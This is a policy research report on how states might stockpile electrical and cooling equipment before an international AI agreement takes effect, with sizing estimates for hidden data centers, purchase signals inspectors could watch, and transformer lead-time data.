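# Buying transformers, switchgear and cooling equipment before an AI agreement takes effect, and how inspectors could account for it

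## Why purchases made before an agreement are hard to see

An international agreement on AI would commit states to limits on how they develop or use AI. No agreement with binding limits is in force, but researchers have drafted several. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and observed that such agreements largely rely on controlling hardware. The most capable AI systems need thousands of specialized chips, which companies house in data centers, buildings that supply power, cooling and network connections. To break an agreement on a large scale, a government would probably need a data center that the other parties did not know about.

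An undeclared data center would need heavy electrical and cooling equipment as well as chips. Other parties could look for one through procurement monitoring, which means watching orders, sales, shipments and imports of this equipment. But a state or firm that expects an agreement can buy equipment before monitoring begins and then leave it out of its declaration. This withheld equipment is called a pre-agreement stockpile.

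### The equipment between the grid and the chip

Electricity travels long distances at high voltage because a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, which reduces the energy lost in the wires. An AI chip needs around one volt and a very large current, so the equipment in between lowers the voltage in stages.

At a large site, power first passes through a large power transformer, a custom-built unit, often over 100 tonnes, that connects the site or a nearby substation to high-voltage lines. A transformer has coils around a steel core. Alternating current in one coil induces a voltage in another, and the ratio of turns in the two coils sets the ratio of the voltages. Smaller, more standard distribution transformers then lower the voltage to the few hundred volts used inside the building. Switchgear (breakers, switches and controls) at each stage routes power, lets staff isolate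 a section for repair, and cuts off the current when a fault occurs. Closer to the chips, power supplies convert alternating current to the low-voltage direct current that electronics use. A small site can skip the large power transformer and connect to the local distribution network.

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site that draws 10 megawatts must get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat. Air or a liquid picks up the heat at the chip. In a typical liquid-cooled system, coolant runs through a metal plate on the chip and passes its heat to a water loop that serves the building. A chiller, which is a refrigeration machine, cools that water and releases the heat outdoors, either directly or through a cooling tower. In the tower, evaporating water carries the heat away. Some sites in cool climates need few chillers or none.

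Electrical equipment may account for under 10% of a data center's cost, according to Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment*, yet a missing item can halt the whole project. An OpenAI manager told The Information that transformers were so hard to get that the company had almost considered assembling its own. Such scarcity makes the equipment worth watching. Early buying is a worry because electrical equipment is a small share of the total cost, so a party could buy it for a future site long before committing money to the chips.

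Much of the equipment also has ordinary uses. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how cooling changes with the size of a site, measured in H100-equivalents (one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip). At 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 megawatts, a site has cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant, which is unusual for a building of about 2,000 square meters. At 1,000, it can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-meter shipping container, with cooling units much like those on many commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten were studying what a satellite could detect, but sales records pose the same difficulty, because an order for a few air-cooled chillers does not show that the buyer runs a data center.

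### Why monitoring measures a flow

Procurement monitoring would start with reports from manufacturers, shippers and customs offices. Analysts would add up the capacity that each buyer or region acquired, subtract the needs of declared data centers and other known users, and ask what the rest was for. If the answers were inadequate, inspectors could ask to visit.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that customs analysts could look for imports far above the known requirements of declared facilities, and that banks could flag large or unusual purchases. Its examples are mostly chips, although the customs proposal also covers other equipment and raw materials.

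The idea of monitoring purchases comes from nuclear nonproliferation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how intelligence agencies watch trade in nuclear-relevant goods through human sources, intercepted shipments and shared intelligence. In one case it recounts, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a mineral with many uses, between 2002 and 2006. Syria said the barite was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. The agency stopped the deliveries after an Israeli airstrike destroyed a building that, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), was very likely a secret reactor. The purchase records were still useful years later, but the IAEA was already investigating the site, following the airstrike and tips from Western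 intelligence agencies. The records helped to test Syria's account of a known building, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

New purchases are a flow, while the equipment that a party holds at a given moment is a stock. The two are related by simple bookkeeping:

S(t) = S₀ + P(t) − R(t)

Here S(t) is the stock at time t, S₀ is the stock on the day monitoring begins, P(t) is everything acquired since then, and R(t) is everything scrapped or sold. Procurement monitoring measures P(t) but not S₀, which has to come from another source. Any error in S₀ carries over into every later estimate, however well inspectors track new purchases. Suppose a party owns transformers with a total rating of 1,000 megavolt-amperes (the usual unit of transformer capacity) but declares only 900. It then buys another 200, all of which inspectors record, and scraps 50 of the declared capacity. Inspectors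 calculate a stock of 1,050, but the true figure is 1,150 because their estimate still leaves out the 100 that the party never declared.

Trade statistics have the same limit. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, a paper from the advocacy group Coalition for Prosperous America, puts U.S. imports of transformers, switchgear and lithium-ion batteries for data centers at more than $70 billion in 2025. That total leaves out equipment made in the United States or imported before 2025, and it does not separate units in service from units in storage. Imports bought early for a hidden site would be included in such a total, but during a construction boom they would be hard to distinguish from ordinary demand.

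Equipment bought before an agreement may still matter even when later purchases far exceed it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, not their share of the world total. The argument seems at least as strong for electrical equipment. They put the life cycle of an AI chip at only a few years, whereas a transformer can serve for decades, so an undeclared stock of transformers shrinks slowly. But because transformers don't compute, a stockpile of them is a threat only if its owner also has chips that have escaped chip tracking.

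### Crates, idle capacity and orders

A pre-agreement stockpile can take several forms, and they leave different evidence.

The simplest case is equipment that the buyer has received but never connected, stored in crates in a warehouse or yard. Its invoices and customs entries date from before the agreement. An unconnected transformer draws no power and gives off no heat, so it doesn't show up in electricity records or thermal images. The owner still has to move and install the equipment before using it, which takes time and involves contractors.

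Installed but idle capacity is equipment at a site that uses only part of it, such as a half-empty data center or a factory with a substation sized for an expansion that never came. The owner may have bought it without an AI agreement in mind. Inspectors could count every unit correctly and still not know what the spare capacity was for. Using it requires no further purchase of that equipment and perhaps little construction. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that many existing data centers already have enough power for a cluster of 5,000 H100 chips, which needs about 6 megawatts. They cite an estimate of roughly 500 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts.

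The last form is an order or a factory slot, for equipment that may not exist yet. The buyer has a contract for a unit that a manufacturer will build later, or has paid to reserve production time. Delivery of a large power transformer can take as long as five years, so a contract signed before an agreement could lead to a shipment well after it. Monitors have a real chance of detecting that shipment if the rules cover deliveries, but rules that cover only new orders would not apply to it.

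### What researchers have proposed

The verification literature covers purchases of data center equipment only briefly. In an appendix, Baker sketches how inspectors might find an undeclared data center. They could use satellites and other remote sensing, monitor purchases of equipment for building and running data centers, and make challenge inspections, which are visits to suspect sites that a party has not declared. Baker calls the sketch hypothetical and "not a policy suggestion". He meant it to show that methods with nuclear precedents could be adapted to AI chips.

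*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a later and longer study, ranks such evidence lower. It identifies six main layers of verification, among them security features in chips, whistleblower programs and national intelligence. It lists information from data center suppliers among 15 supplementary mechanisms. This information would consist of suppliers' public statements and documents that they disclose privately. The study ranks the supplementary mechanisms lower because they appear either too limited in scope to complete any verification goal or clearly possible to circumvent, even if implemented well. It gives this reason for all 15 together and does not specify which part applies to suppliers. Equipment bought before monitoring began would be one example of limited scope.

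They do see some value in weak methods, because the effort to get around one can make a violator easier to catch with a stronger one. A state that hid a data center underwater to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build there, whose employees could reveal the project. Employees may also be able to reveal old equipment orders. An engineer at a transformer factory could remember an unusual customer from three years before the agreement, even if no official was collecting sales data then.

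Scher and Thiergart would focus monitoring mainly on chips. They argue that small clusters are easy to hide and that more than 80% of data center power goes to work other than AI, so a regime built around data centers would cover many sites that have no AI chips. The chip supply chain is also narrow, with fewer than 20 fabrication plants to monitor. They still conclude that an agreement would benefit from monitoring data center construction too.

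The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed text for examining this problem. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans AI training above 10²⁴ computational operations and monitors training above 10²². Any cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be housed in a declared facility. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party would submit a register of these clusters, listing the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Parties would update the register at least every 90 days.

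The draft doesn't make clear how much electrical and cooling equipment it covers. It defines "AI hardware" as computer hardware including power supplies and cooling equipment, which may or may not include a transformer outside the building. The register covers only chips and their connections. Scher and colleagues would also limit chip production to prevent stockpiling and have authorities collect several years of past sales records from chip manufacturers and distributors. They propose no equivalent for transformers, switchgear or chillers.

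The other proposals have the same gap. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in all eight proposals into categories, none of which covers purchases of electrical or cooling equipment. The nearest categories are financial intelligence and power consumption monitoring. A non-exhaustive search found no direct analysis of stockpiling this equipment before an AI agreement. Researchers study the equipment's supply for other reasons. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026), for instance, examines weaknesses in electrical equipment procurement as an obstacle to powering AI.

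### Correct declarations and complete ones

If purchase records cannot show how much equipment parties already owned when the agreement took effect, the parties have to declare it. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that most existing chip capacity would come under control through declarations that parties make when they join, and that detection would then target whatever remained hidden. START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the Chemical Weapons Convention also relied on declarations of existing holdings.

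A declaration is correct if the items on it match their descriptions, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can check correctness by going to the listed sites and counting, but to check completeness they need evidence about places that are not on the list.

Nuclear inspectors have a better record at declared facilities than at finding undeclared ones. Baker found no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards. Yet the same system repeatedly failed to detect facilities that states had not declared, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. It learned of those in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from national intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special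 powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War. States later gave inspectors broader access under agreements called Additional Protocols, and Baker knows of no major failure under that stronger system.

Inspectors should find it easier to check that declared transformers match their descriptions than to check that none were left out, because a large unit carries a plate with its rating and serial number and is too heavy to move quickly. Finding undeclared equipment looks harder than it was for nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium are relatively rare and emit radiation, which helps inspectors track them, while transformers and chillers serve hospitals, factories and towns everywhere.

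## How much equipment one hidden data center would need

Suppose inspectors discover that a party left 10 megavolt-amperes (MVA) of transformers out of its declaration. To judge how much that matters, they need to know how many chips those transformers could power. Inspectors can use the same arithmetic to work out how much equipment a given number of chips would need.

### From chips to equipment

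Four formulas do most of the work:

computing load (kW) = number of chips × power per chip (kW)

site load (kW) = computing load × (1 + cooling overhead)

transformer capacity (kVA) = site load ÷ power factor

cooling (tons) = computing load (kW) ÷ 3.517

The power per chip has to include its share of the rest of the server. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but the server's processors, memory and fans also draw power. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, starts from Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server, which is rated at 10.2 kW, or about 1.28 kW per chip. Real jobs draw about 80% of that rating, so Parshall uses 1 kW per chip.

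Current and voltage in an alternating-current circuit are slightly out of step, so a transformer has to carry more current than the useful power alone would require. The power factor accounts for this. Trane's *Built to Power Data Centers at Scale*, a design that the cooling manufacturer prepared with the electrical manufacturer Eaton, assumes a power factor of 0.95.

Chiller makers, at least in the United States, rate their machines in tons of refrigeration. One ton is 3.517 kW, the cooling a short ton of ice provides as it melts over 24 hours. The formula counts only the heat from the computers, and fans, pumps and battery systems inside the building add a little more.

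The number of units needed is the required capacity divided by the capacity of one unit, rounded up, plus spares. Engineers write N for the minimum number of units that can carry the load, N+1 for one more than that, and 2N for two complete sets.

### A site with 20,000 H100s

Parshall works out that about 20,000 H100s could perform 10²⁷ computational operations in two years of constant running. The same cluster would pass the 10²⁴ limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues in about 18 hours. With a cooling overhead of 60%, the site needs:

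- 20,000 × 1 kW = 20 MW for computing
- 20 MW × 1.6 = 32 MW in total
- 32 MW ÷ 0.95 = about 34 MVA of transformer capacity
- 20,000 kW ÷ 3.517 = about 5,700 tons of cooling

The overhead is the least certain of these inputs. Parshall gives a range of 30% to 110%. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data center industry, puts cooling at 10–30% of a site's electricity, equivalent to an overhead of roughly 11–43%. The estimates may differ partly because overhead is higher at peak than on average. The data center in Schneider Electric's *7,392 kW, Tier III, ANSI, Chilled Water, Liquid-cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB200)* has an average annual overhead of 12–15%, depending on the city, but its peak load is 42% above the computing load. Transformers have to carry the peak load, so using the annual average would underestimate the equipment needed.

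An estimate of 1 kW per chip could also be too low for this purpose. A cautious engineer would plan for the server's full rating, which raises the total to about 41 MW and 43 MVA. Using 1 kW per chip and Schneider Electric's 42% gives about 30 MVA. A buyer equipping this site would therefore look for 30 to 43 MVA before adding spares.

### The equipment list

Manufacturers publish reference designs, standard plans that show customers how to combine their products. Inspectors can use these plans to work out how many machines a data center of a given size in megawatts would need.

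Schneider Electric's *56 MW (IEC), OCP-compatible, indirect air cooling, 55000 m2* (2016) is the closest match for the largest equipment. The plan's server racks are too low in power for modern AI servers, but the equipment upstream depends mainly on the total load. The site draws up to 80 MVA from a line at 90,000 to 140,000 volts. Three 40 MVA transformers lower the voltage to between 10,000 and 15,000 volts (medium voltage), and any two of them can carry the whole site. Then 36 2.5 MVA distribution transformers lower it to 400 volts. Each distribution transformer has its own backup generator and main low-voltage switchboard.

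Schneider Electric's *3818 kW, Tier III, NAM, Chilled Water, Liquid-Cooled & Air-Cooled AI Clusters* includes more spares. It uses three 2.5 MVA transformers for the computers and two 1.5 MVA transformers for the chillers, again with one generator and one main switchboard per transformer. The transformers total 10.5 MVA, but the peak load of about 6.3 MW needs only 6.6 MVA.

Battery units keep computers running in the seconds before generators start. The Schneider Electric plan for GB200 chips has eight 1.5 MW battery units for a computing load of 7.4 MW. Vertiv's *High Density Reference Design for AI* uses eight chillers, two of them spare, for a computing load of 6.9 MW. Each chiller has a capacity of 1,481 kW (about 420 tons).

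The table scales these plans to three sizes of site. The lower number in each range is enough to carry the load with no spares, and the higher one includes spares in the same proportion as the manufacturer's plan.

| | 1,000 H100s | 20,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site load | 1.6 MW | 32 MW | 160 MW |
| Transformer capacity needed | 1.7 MVA | 34 MVA | 168 MVA |
| Cooling needed | 280 tons | 5,700 tons | 28,400 tons |
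| Large power transformers (40 MVA) | 0 | 1–2 | 5–8 |
| Medium-voltage switchgear line-ups | 0–1 | 3–4 | about 16 |
| Distribution transformers (mostly 2.5 MVA) | 1–2 | 14–27 | 68–132 |
| Main low-voltage switchboards | 1–2 | 14–27 | 68–132 |
| Backup generators (mostly about 2.5 MVA) | 0–2 | 0–27 | 0–132 |
| Battery units (1.5 MW) | 0–2 | 0–22 | 0–109 |
| Chillers (420 tons) | 1–2 | 14–24 | 68–116 |

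The ranges for generators and batteries start at zero because a hidden site might have neither. An AI training run can resume from its last saved copy after a power cut, so the site could go without the backup power that a bank or hospital needs. Schneider Electric's 56 MW plan also puts the batteries for its computers inside the server racks, so an order for that site would not include large central units.

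Total capacity is a safer basis for comparison than the number of machines, because the number depends heavily on the size of each one. Trane uses about ten 3,000-ton chillers for a block of 102.4 MW. Their total of about 30,000 tons is close to the 29,100 tons that the formula gives. With chillers that large, the 20,000-chip site would need two, or three with a spare, instead of 14 to 24.

Spares also make it harder for an inspector to estimate a data center's load from its equipment, because an owner who accepted a higher risk of outages could connect more computers to the same transformers. In Schneider Electric's 3.8 MW plan, the transformers could in principle support roughly 50% more load. The equipment's full rating is therefore an upper limit on the load it can supply, and the normal load may be well below that.

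### Newer chips need less of it

Parshall counts an eight-chip server with Nvidia's newer B200 chips as about 18 H100-equivalents. It is rated at 14.3 kW, or 0.79 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.28 kW for the H100 server. For a liquid-cooled server with GB200 chips, the figure is about 0.66 kW. On the same assumptions as before, 20,000 H100-equivalents would need about 20 MW with B200s or 17 MW with GB200s, instead of 32 MW with H100s. The transformer capacity needed would fall from 34 MVA to about 21 MVA with B200s or 18 MVA with GB200s.

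The need for chillers can fall further. Schneider Electric's plan for GB200s supplies the liquid-cooling system with water at 37°C. In a wide range of climates, fluid coolers (outdoor coils with fans) can cool water to that temperature, with help from evaporating water on days above about 32°C. Liquid carries away 87% of the heat from the AI racks, so the chillers handle only the rest and the heat from networking racks, together about a quarter of the total. For 20,000 H100-equivalents, that would mean about 750 tons of chillers instead of 5,700.

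Vertiv designed its plan around the same 48 racks of GB200 chips but included eight large chillers. Schneider Electric's 56 MW plan has no chillers and instead cools the servers with 252 units that pass heat to the outside air, helped by evaporating water in warm weather. An order for chillers is therefore weak evidence that a buyer is building a data center, and inspectors can't treat the lack of an order as evidence that the buyer isn't.

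More efficient chips also let a party get more computing from equipment it already holds. The 10 MVA in the inspectors' example could supply about 5,900 H100s, or enough GB200s to match the computing capacity of about 11,000 H100s. A stockpile bought for 20,000 H100s could later support nearly 38,000 H100-equivalents without another transformer, unless changes in chip cooling and voltage had made the old equipment unsuitable. An inspector should therefore base the estimate on the most efficient chips the party could obtain, not those common when it bought the equipment.

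### Why small sites don't need the large transformer

Local utilities distribute power from substations to neighborhoods and groups of businesses through medium-voltage lines called feeders. At 13,200 volts, a 34 MVA site would draw nearly 1,500 amperes. Parshall cites a maximum of 330 amperes for a typical feeder and a standard breaker size of 1,200 amperes. At 110,000 volts, the same site would draw only about 180 amperes, so a site this large usually connects to a high-voltage line and needs its own large power transformer.

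A site with 1,000 H100s would draw only about 74 amperes from the same feeder. A single distribution transformer in a metal cabinet on the ground can step that power down directly from medium voltage to the 400 or 480 volts the building uses. Transformers of this kind are available up to about 3 MVA. The operator of the hidden site would not have to buy a large transformer, because the one in the utility's substation already serves thousands of other customers and would supply the site too.

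No exact size separates data centers that can use a medium-voltage connection from those that need a high-voltage one. Schneider Electric's 3.8 MW plan uses medium voltage, and its 56 MW plan needs a high-voltage connection. Parshall reports that the median feeder at Portland General Electric, an American utility, has a peak load of 6.5 MVA. That is as much as 3,900 H100s would need, or GB200s equivalent to about 7,300 H100s. A utility can also build one or more dedicated feeders for a larger customer.

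A party trying to avoid attention by staying below this limit also doesn't need large power transformers, which take the longest to arrive. Jhaveri's *The AI data center bill of materials* gives delivery times of about 80 to 210 weeks for these transformers, compared with 45 to 80 for switchgear.

### Which purchases stand out

Nearly everything on the list has other buyers, so an analyst can often learn more from the size of an order than from the type of equipment. The ratings below are rough judgments.

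| | 1,000 H100s | 20,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | Not needed | Ordinary for a utility, unusual for others | Rare outside utilities and heavy industry |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | Ordinary | Ordinary for a factory | Unusual for one site |
| Distribution transformers and low-voltage switchboards | Ordinary | Unusual for one building | Rare for one building |
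| Chillers | Ordinary | Unusual | Rare |
| Backup generators | Ordinary | Suggests a data center | Strongly suggests one |
| Large battery units | Suggests a data center | Strongly suggests one | Strongly suggests one |
| Coolant distribution units | Strongly suggests one | Strongly suggests one | Strongly suggests one |

Large power transformers are easy to count but reveal little about what the buyer will do with them. Parshall estimates that the United States has about 60,000 distribution substations, which typically handle 10 to 100 MW each, so a 40 MVA transformer is a normal purchase for a utility. The same purchase by another buyer is more informative. In Schneider Electric's 56 MW plan, the data center's owner buys the large transformers, because the utility's responsibility ends at the meter. But a government that controlled its utility could order them in the utility's name. Buying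 enough equipment for 100,000 chips has fewer innocent explanations, because Parshall finds only about fifty industrial sites in the United States that average 150 MW or more, and they belong to well-documented industries such as oil refining, steel and chip manufacturing.

An order for one or two distribution transformers could be for a hospital, a factory or an office tower. An order for 20 is harder to explain for a single building, but solar farms and large factories place orders of that size, and utilities buy far more. The same kinds of customers buy switchgear. Hospitals also buy backup generators, but rarely a dozen or more large ones for the same address.

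Koopmanschap and Barten's figures show that cooling equipment is more common at smaller sizes. Large cooling-tower plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 20,000 H100s might occupy only about 5,000 square meters, so a 5,700-ton cooling plant would be unusual for a building that size. But sales records don't usually give the building's floor area, and an airport or a district cooling network could place the same order. The air-cooled chillers of a 1,000-chip site would attract less notice, because the 3% of commercial buildings with central chillers contain 19% of all commercial floor space. A 100-chip site (160 kW, or about 28 tons of cooling) needs only two to six small indoor units with outdoor condensers, and 43% of commercial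 buildings have packaged air conditioners of this general kind.

Battery units above a megawatt are stronger evidence, since few buildings other than data centers and exceptions such as chip factories need to carry so much load through a power cut. The clearest sign is the coolant distribution unit, a cabinet of pumps and heat exchangers that transfers heat from the liquid around the chips to the building's water supply. Apart from AI data centers, its main buyers are other operators of liquid-cooled computers, such as scientific supercomputing centers. Vertiv's plan uses 12 of these units for 48 racks of GB200s. According to Trane, the cooling capacity of the largest models grew from about 100 kW to 10 MW in under five years, so few powerful ones can date from before the AI boom.

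A party can avoid buying these cabinets by using air-cooled chips, but it then needs more transformers and chillers for the same computing. With B200s instead of GB200s, it would need roughly a fifth more transformer capacity. A party might accept this modest increase to make its orders look ordinary, so monitors should not expect to find every site by tracking the cabinets.

Small sites are a serious gap because they can do a great deal of computing. On Parshall's assumptions, 1,000 H100s would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. A party could also split a larger project across several sites. Parshall estimates that 12 sites of 2,048 H100s each, linked by ordinary internet connections, could finish a run of 10²⁷ operations within two years. Each site would draw 3.3 MW, which two or three distribution transformers could supply. Together, the 12 sites would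 need slightly more electrical equipment than the single site with 20,000 chips, but sellers would receive a dozen unremarkable orders, none of which included a large power transformer.

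## How long the equipment takes to buy

Price is unlikely to stop a party from buying early. Power Peak Digest, a trade site, reports that transformers of 50 to 100 MVA in recent European orders cost $30,000–35,000 per MVA. At that price, 34 MVA of large power transformers for 20,000 H100s would cost $1.0–1.2 million. The chips would cost about $600 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues use, so even a large premium for quick delivery of the transformers would be small by comparison.

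In 2025, American buyers waited an average of about two and a half years for a power transformer, so a party that ordered one on the first day of talks might not receive it until well after the parties had signed.

### From 2022 to late 2026

Before the pandemic, a large power transformer usually took 7 to 14 months to arrive, according to *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026). By August 2022, near the peak of the hurricane season, coastal utilities in the United States faced unprecedented delays in getting new transformers (Behr, *Transformer shortage hits utilities in storm season*, 2022). The most widely quoted figures since then come from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, by its analysts Chopra and Boucher, puts the average lead time at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024, with a range of 80 to 210 weeks for large units. The average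 was 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, down 10 weeks from the quarter before, according to *Mind the gap* (Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske).

Wood Mackenzie does not seem to have published a newer average, and the law firm Foley & Lardner was still citing the 2025 survey in 2026. Other evidence suggests that the wait has stopped growing. POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* cites a Wood Mackenzie estimate that the supply of power transformers fell 30% short of U.S. demand in 2025, and Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment* estimates the 2026 shortfall at 15%. Power Peak Digest, reporting on work by the research firm Rystad Energy, says that lead times and prices largely stopped rising over the past year.

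In Europe and North America, transformers above 20 MVA still take more than 12 months to buy and those of 100 MVA or more take over 24, with some large units taking three to six years. A site with 20,000 H100s needs one or two transformers of about 40 MVA. The wait for these may be shorter than Wood Mackenzie's average of 128 weeks, which mixes all sizes because the firm classifies lead times by type of transformer rather than by voltage or other specifications (*Making the connection*, 2025).

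Buyers waited three to six months for distribution transformers in 2019 and one to two years or longer by 2024, according to U.S. Department of Energy figures cited in Kizhakedath's *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market* (2026). Many utilities stockpiled pole-top transformers, the small units that serve houses, in 2022 and 2023. They later ordered fewer, and lead times for them began to ease. But the wait for pad-mounted transformers, the ground-level type that a data center would use, rose to about 75 weeks, according to Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*. It was still rising in the second quarter of 2025, and Wood Mackenzie expected the shortage of three-phase models, which large buildings need, to get worse.

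Demand from data centers is one reason the equipment takes so long to buy. Invezz's *US data center electrical equipment market to reach $65B by 2030* (2026) cites a Wood Mackenzie forecast that the largest data centers will need 9,395 pad-mounted transformers in 2030, up from 1,573 in 2025. A site with 20,000 H100s would need 14 to 27 of them, less than 2% of the 2025 figure.

Switchgear arrives sooner, with an average lead time of 44 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, slightly less than in the quarter before. Jhaveri's range of 45 to 80 weeks suggests that many buyers wait longer. High-voltage circuit breakers take two to three years in Europe and North America. A site that connects directly to a high-voltage line needs these breakers and a large power transformer, which is also slow to obtain.

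There seems to be no public average lead time for chillers. The American Public Power Association cites a Wood Mackenzie report that gives 18 to 36 months for critical data center components, but the report is about electrical equipment and may not cover cooling. This gap matters little for a party with newer chips, which need few chillers. Lead times for diesel backup generators are equally hard to find, but they matter little for a party willing to run without backup power. Some developers now plan to generate their own electricity to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but they have to wait for generating equipment instead. Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid* describes multiyear backlogs for gas turbines at Siemens Energy and GE Vernova, two of the main manufacturers.

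### Why the shortage has lasted

Demand for transformers rose quickly after years of little growth. Wood Mackenzie estimates, reported in POWER Magazine, show that U.S. demand grew by 119% for power transformers and 34% for distribution transformers between 2019 and 2025. Demand grew most, by 274%, for the step-up transformers that connect power plants to the grid, because each new solar or wind farm needs one. Boucher and colleagues also list storm damage, electric vehicles, new factories and data centers as sources of demand. Many old units need replacing too, since 55% of the distribution transformers in service are more than 33 years old.

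Manufacturers have struggled to respond, partly because they depend on a few specialized inputs. A transformer's core is made of grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals are aligned to reduce the energy lost each time the current reverses. The United States has only one producer, so many manufacturers import the steel or partly finished cores, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Transformer troubles*. The price of the steel roughly doubled after January 2020. Copper is also a constraint because few suppliers can make wire to the unusual specifications the windings need. A 50% U.S. tariff on copper has probably made this worse.

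Waiting for smaller parts can also delay a whole unit. In *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, Patel (2026) reports lead times of two years for bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through a transformer's metal tank. Skilled workers are scarce, and manufacturers give this as a main reason for not raising output. They must also test each large unit at high voltage before shipping it, so the number of test bays can limit a factory's deliveries, although there is little public data on how often this happens.

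Customers slow production by ordering so many designs, because a factory that keeps switching between designs cannot work as fast as one that repeats a few. The Department of Energy has counted more than 80,000 varieties of distribution transformer in the United States.

By 2025, power transformers cost 77% more than in 2019, and medium-voltage switchgear cost 50% more than in 2021. Such increases would normally draw in new factories, but Chopra and Boucher explain that a transformer factory can take decades to pay for itself. Existing manufacturers already have full order books and higher margins, so they have little reason to risk building too much.

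Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, disputes that there is a shortage. He told POWER Magazine that he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the engineering drawings. He thinks the real obstacle is that utilities buy only from manufacturers on their approved lists. Tarver profits from selling transformers, and the magazine notes that his account is hard to check. Still, the averages are an imperfect guide to how long a hidden site would wait for equipment. They come largely from utilities and developers with strict requirements, whereas a party equipping a hidden site could accept an unfamiliar manufacturer or a design that no American utility would approve.

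### The outlook to 2030

In November 2026, researchers at Johns Hopkins University published a study of how much grid equipment the United States could obtain by 2030. Yao and Dvorkin (2026), in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, begin by working out how much equipment the country will need each year:

TC(y) = C(y) + Σ TC(k) × ΔF(y − k)

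TC(y) is the total capacity to install in year y, and C(y) is the part that serves new power plants and new demand. The sum adds replacements by multiplying the capacity installed in each earlier year k by the share that fails at age y − k. The failure rates imply that half of all transformers last longer than about 46 years under normal conditions, or 39 years under heavier use.

Yao and Dvorkin then convert this capacity into tons of steel, copper and other materials, using lists of what each type of equipment contains. They estimate how much of each material U.S. manufacturers could get from trade and production tables. Finally, a model divides the materials among the types of equipment, and whatever it cannot supply counts as a shortage. The main results for 2030 are:

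| Scenario for 2030 | Shortage of all equipment | Shortage of grid transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate growth | 16.0% | None |
| High growth | 28.5% | 14.5% |
| High growth with a trade disruption | 36.2% | 25.0% |
| High growth with better use of existing transformers | 22.3% | 5.0% |

"All equipment" includes transformers, inverters, battery units and similar machines, but not chillers. In the trade disruption scenario, material supplies from less predictable trading partners fall by 70%. Copper runs out first, in 2027. The results are sensitive to how much material the industry can claim. Under high growth, the overall shortage ranges from 21.4% to 36.7% even when only the industry's historical shares of material are used.

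The study is a poor guide to the current queue. It shows no shortage in 2025 or 2026, but Wood Mackenzie estimates that power transformers were 30% short in 2025 and 15% short in 2026. The results differ at least partly because Yao and Dvorkin had no consistent data on manufacturing capacity and used materials as a stand-in. They acknowledge that lead times and factory limits could make real shortages worse, and they present their results as scenarios rather than forecasts.

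Their model also gives grid transformers priority over the equipment inside data centers. Under moderate growth, almost half the demand for data center transformers therefore goes unmet in 2027, while the grid gets everything it needs. In practice, Dvorkin expects transformers to go first to "whoever can pay the highest premium" (quoted in Tuddenham 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*). A well-funded data center developer would then do better than in the model, and a small utility would do worse.

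Even a severe national shortage would leave enough equipment for one hidden site. In the high-growth scenario, the United States still obtains 631.5 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) of grid transformers in 2030. A site with 20,000 H100s would need 34 MVA, or about 0.005% of that, and a hundred such sites would need about 0.5%. A shortage makes the equipment slower and more expensive to get, but a determined buyer can outbid other buyers.

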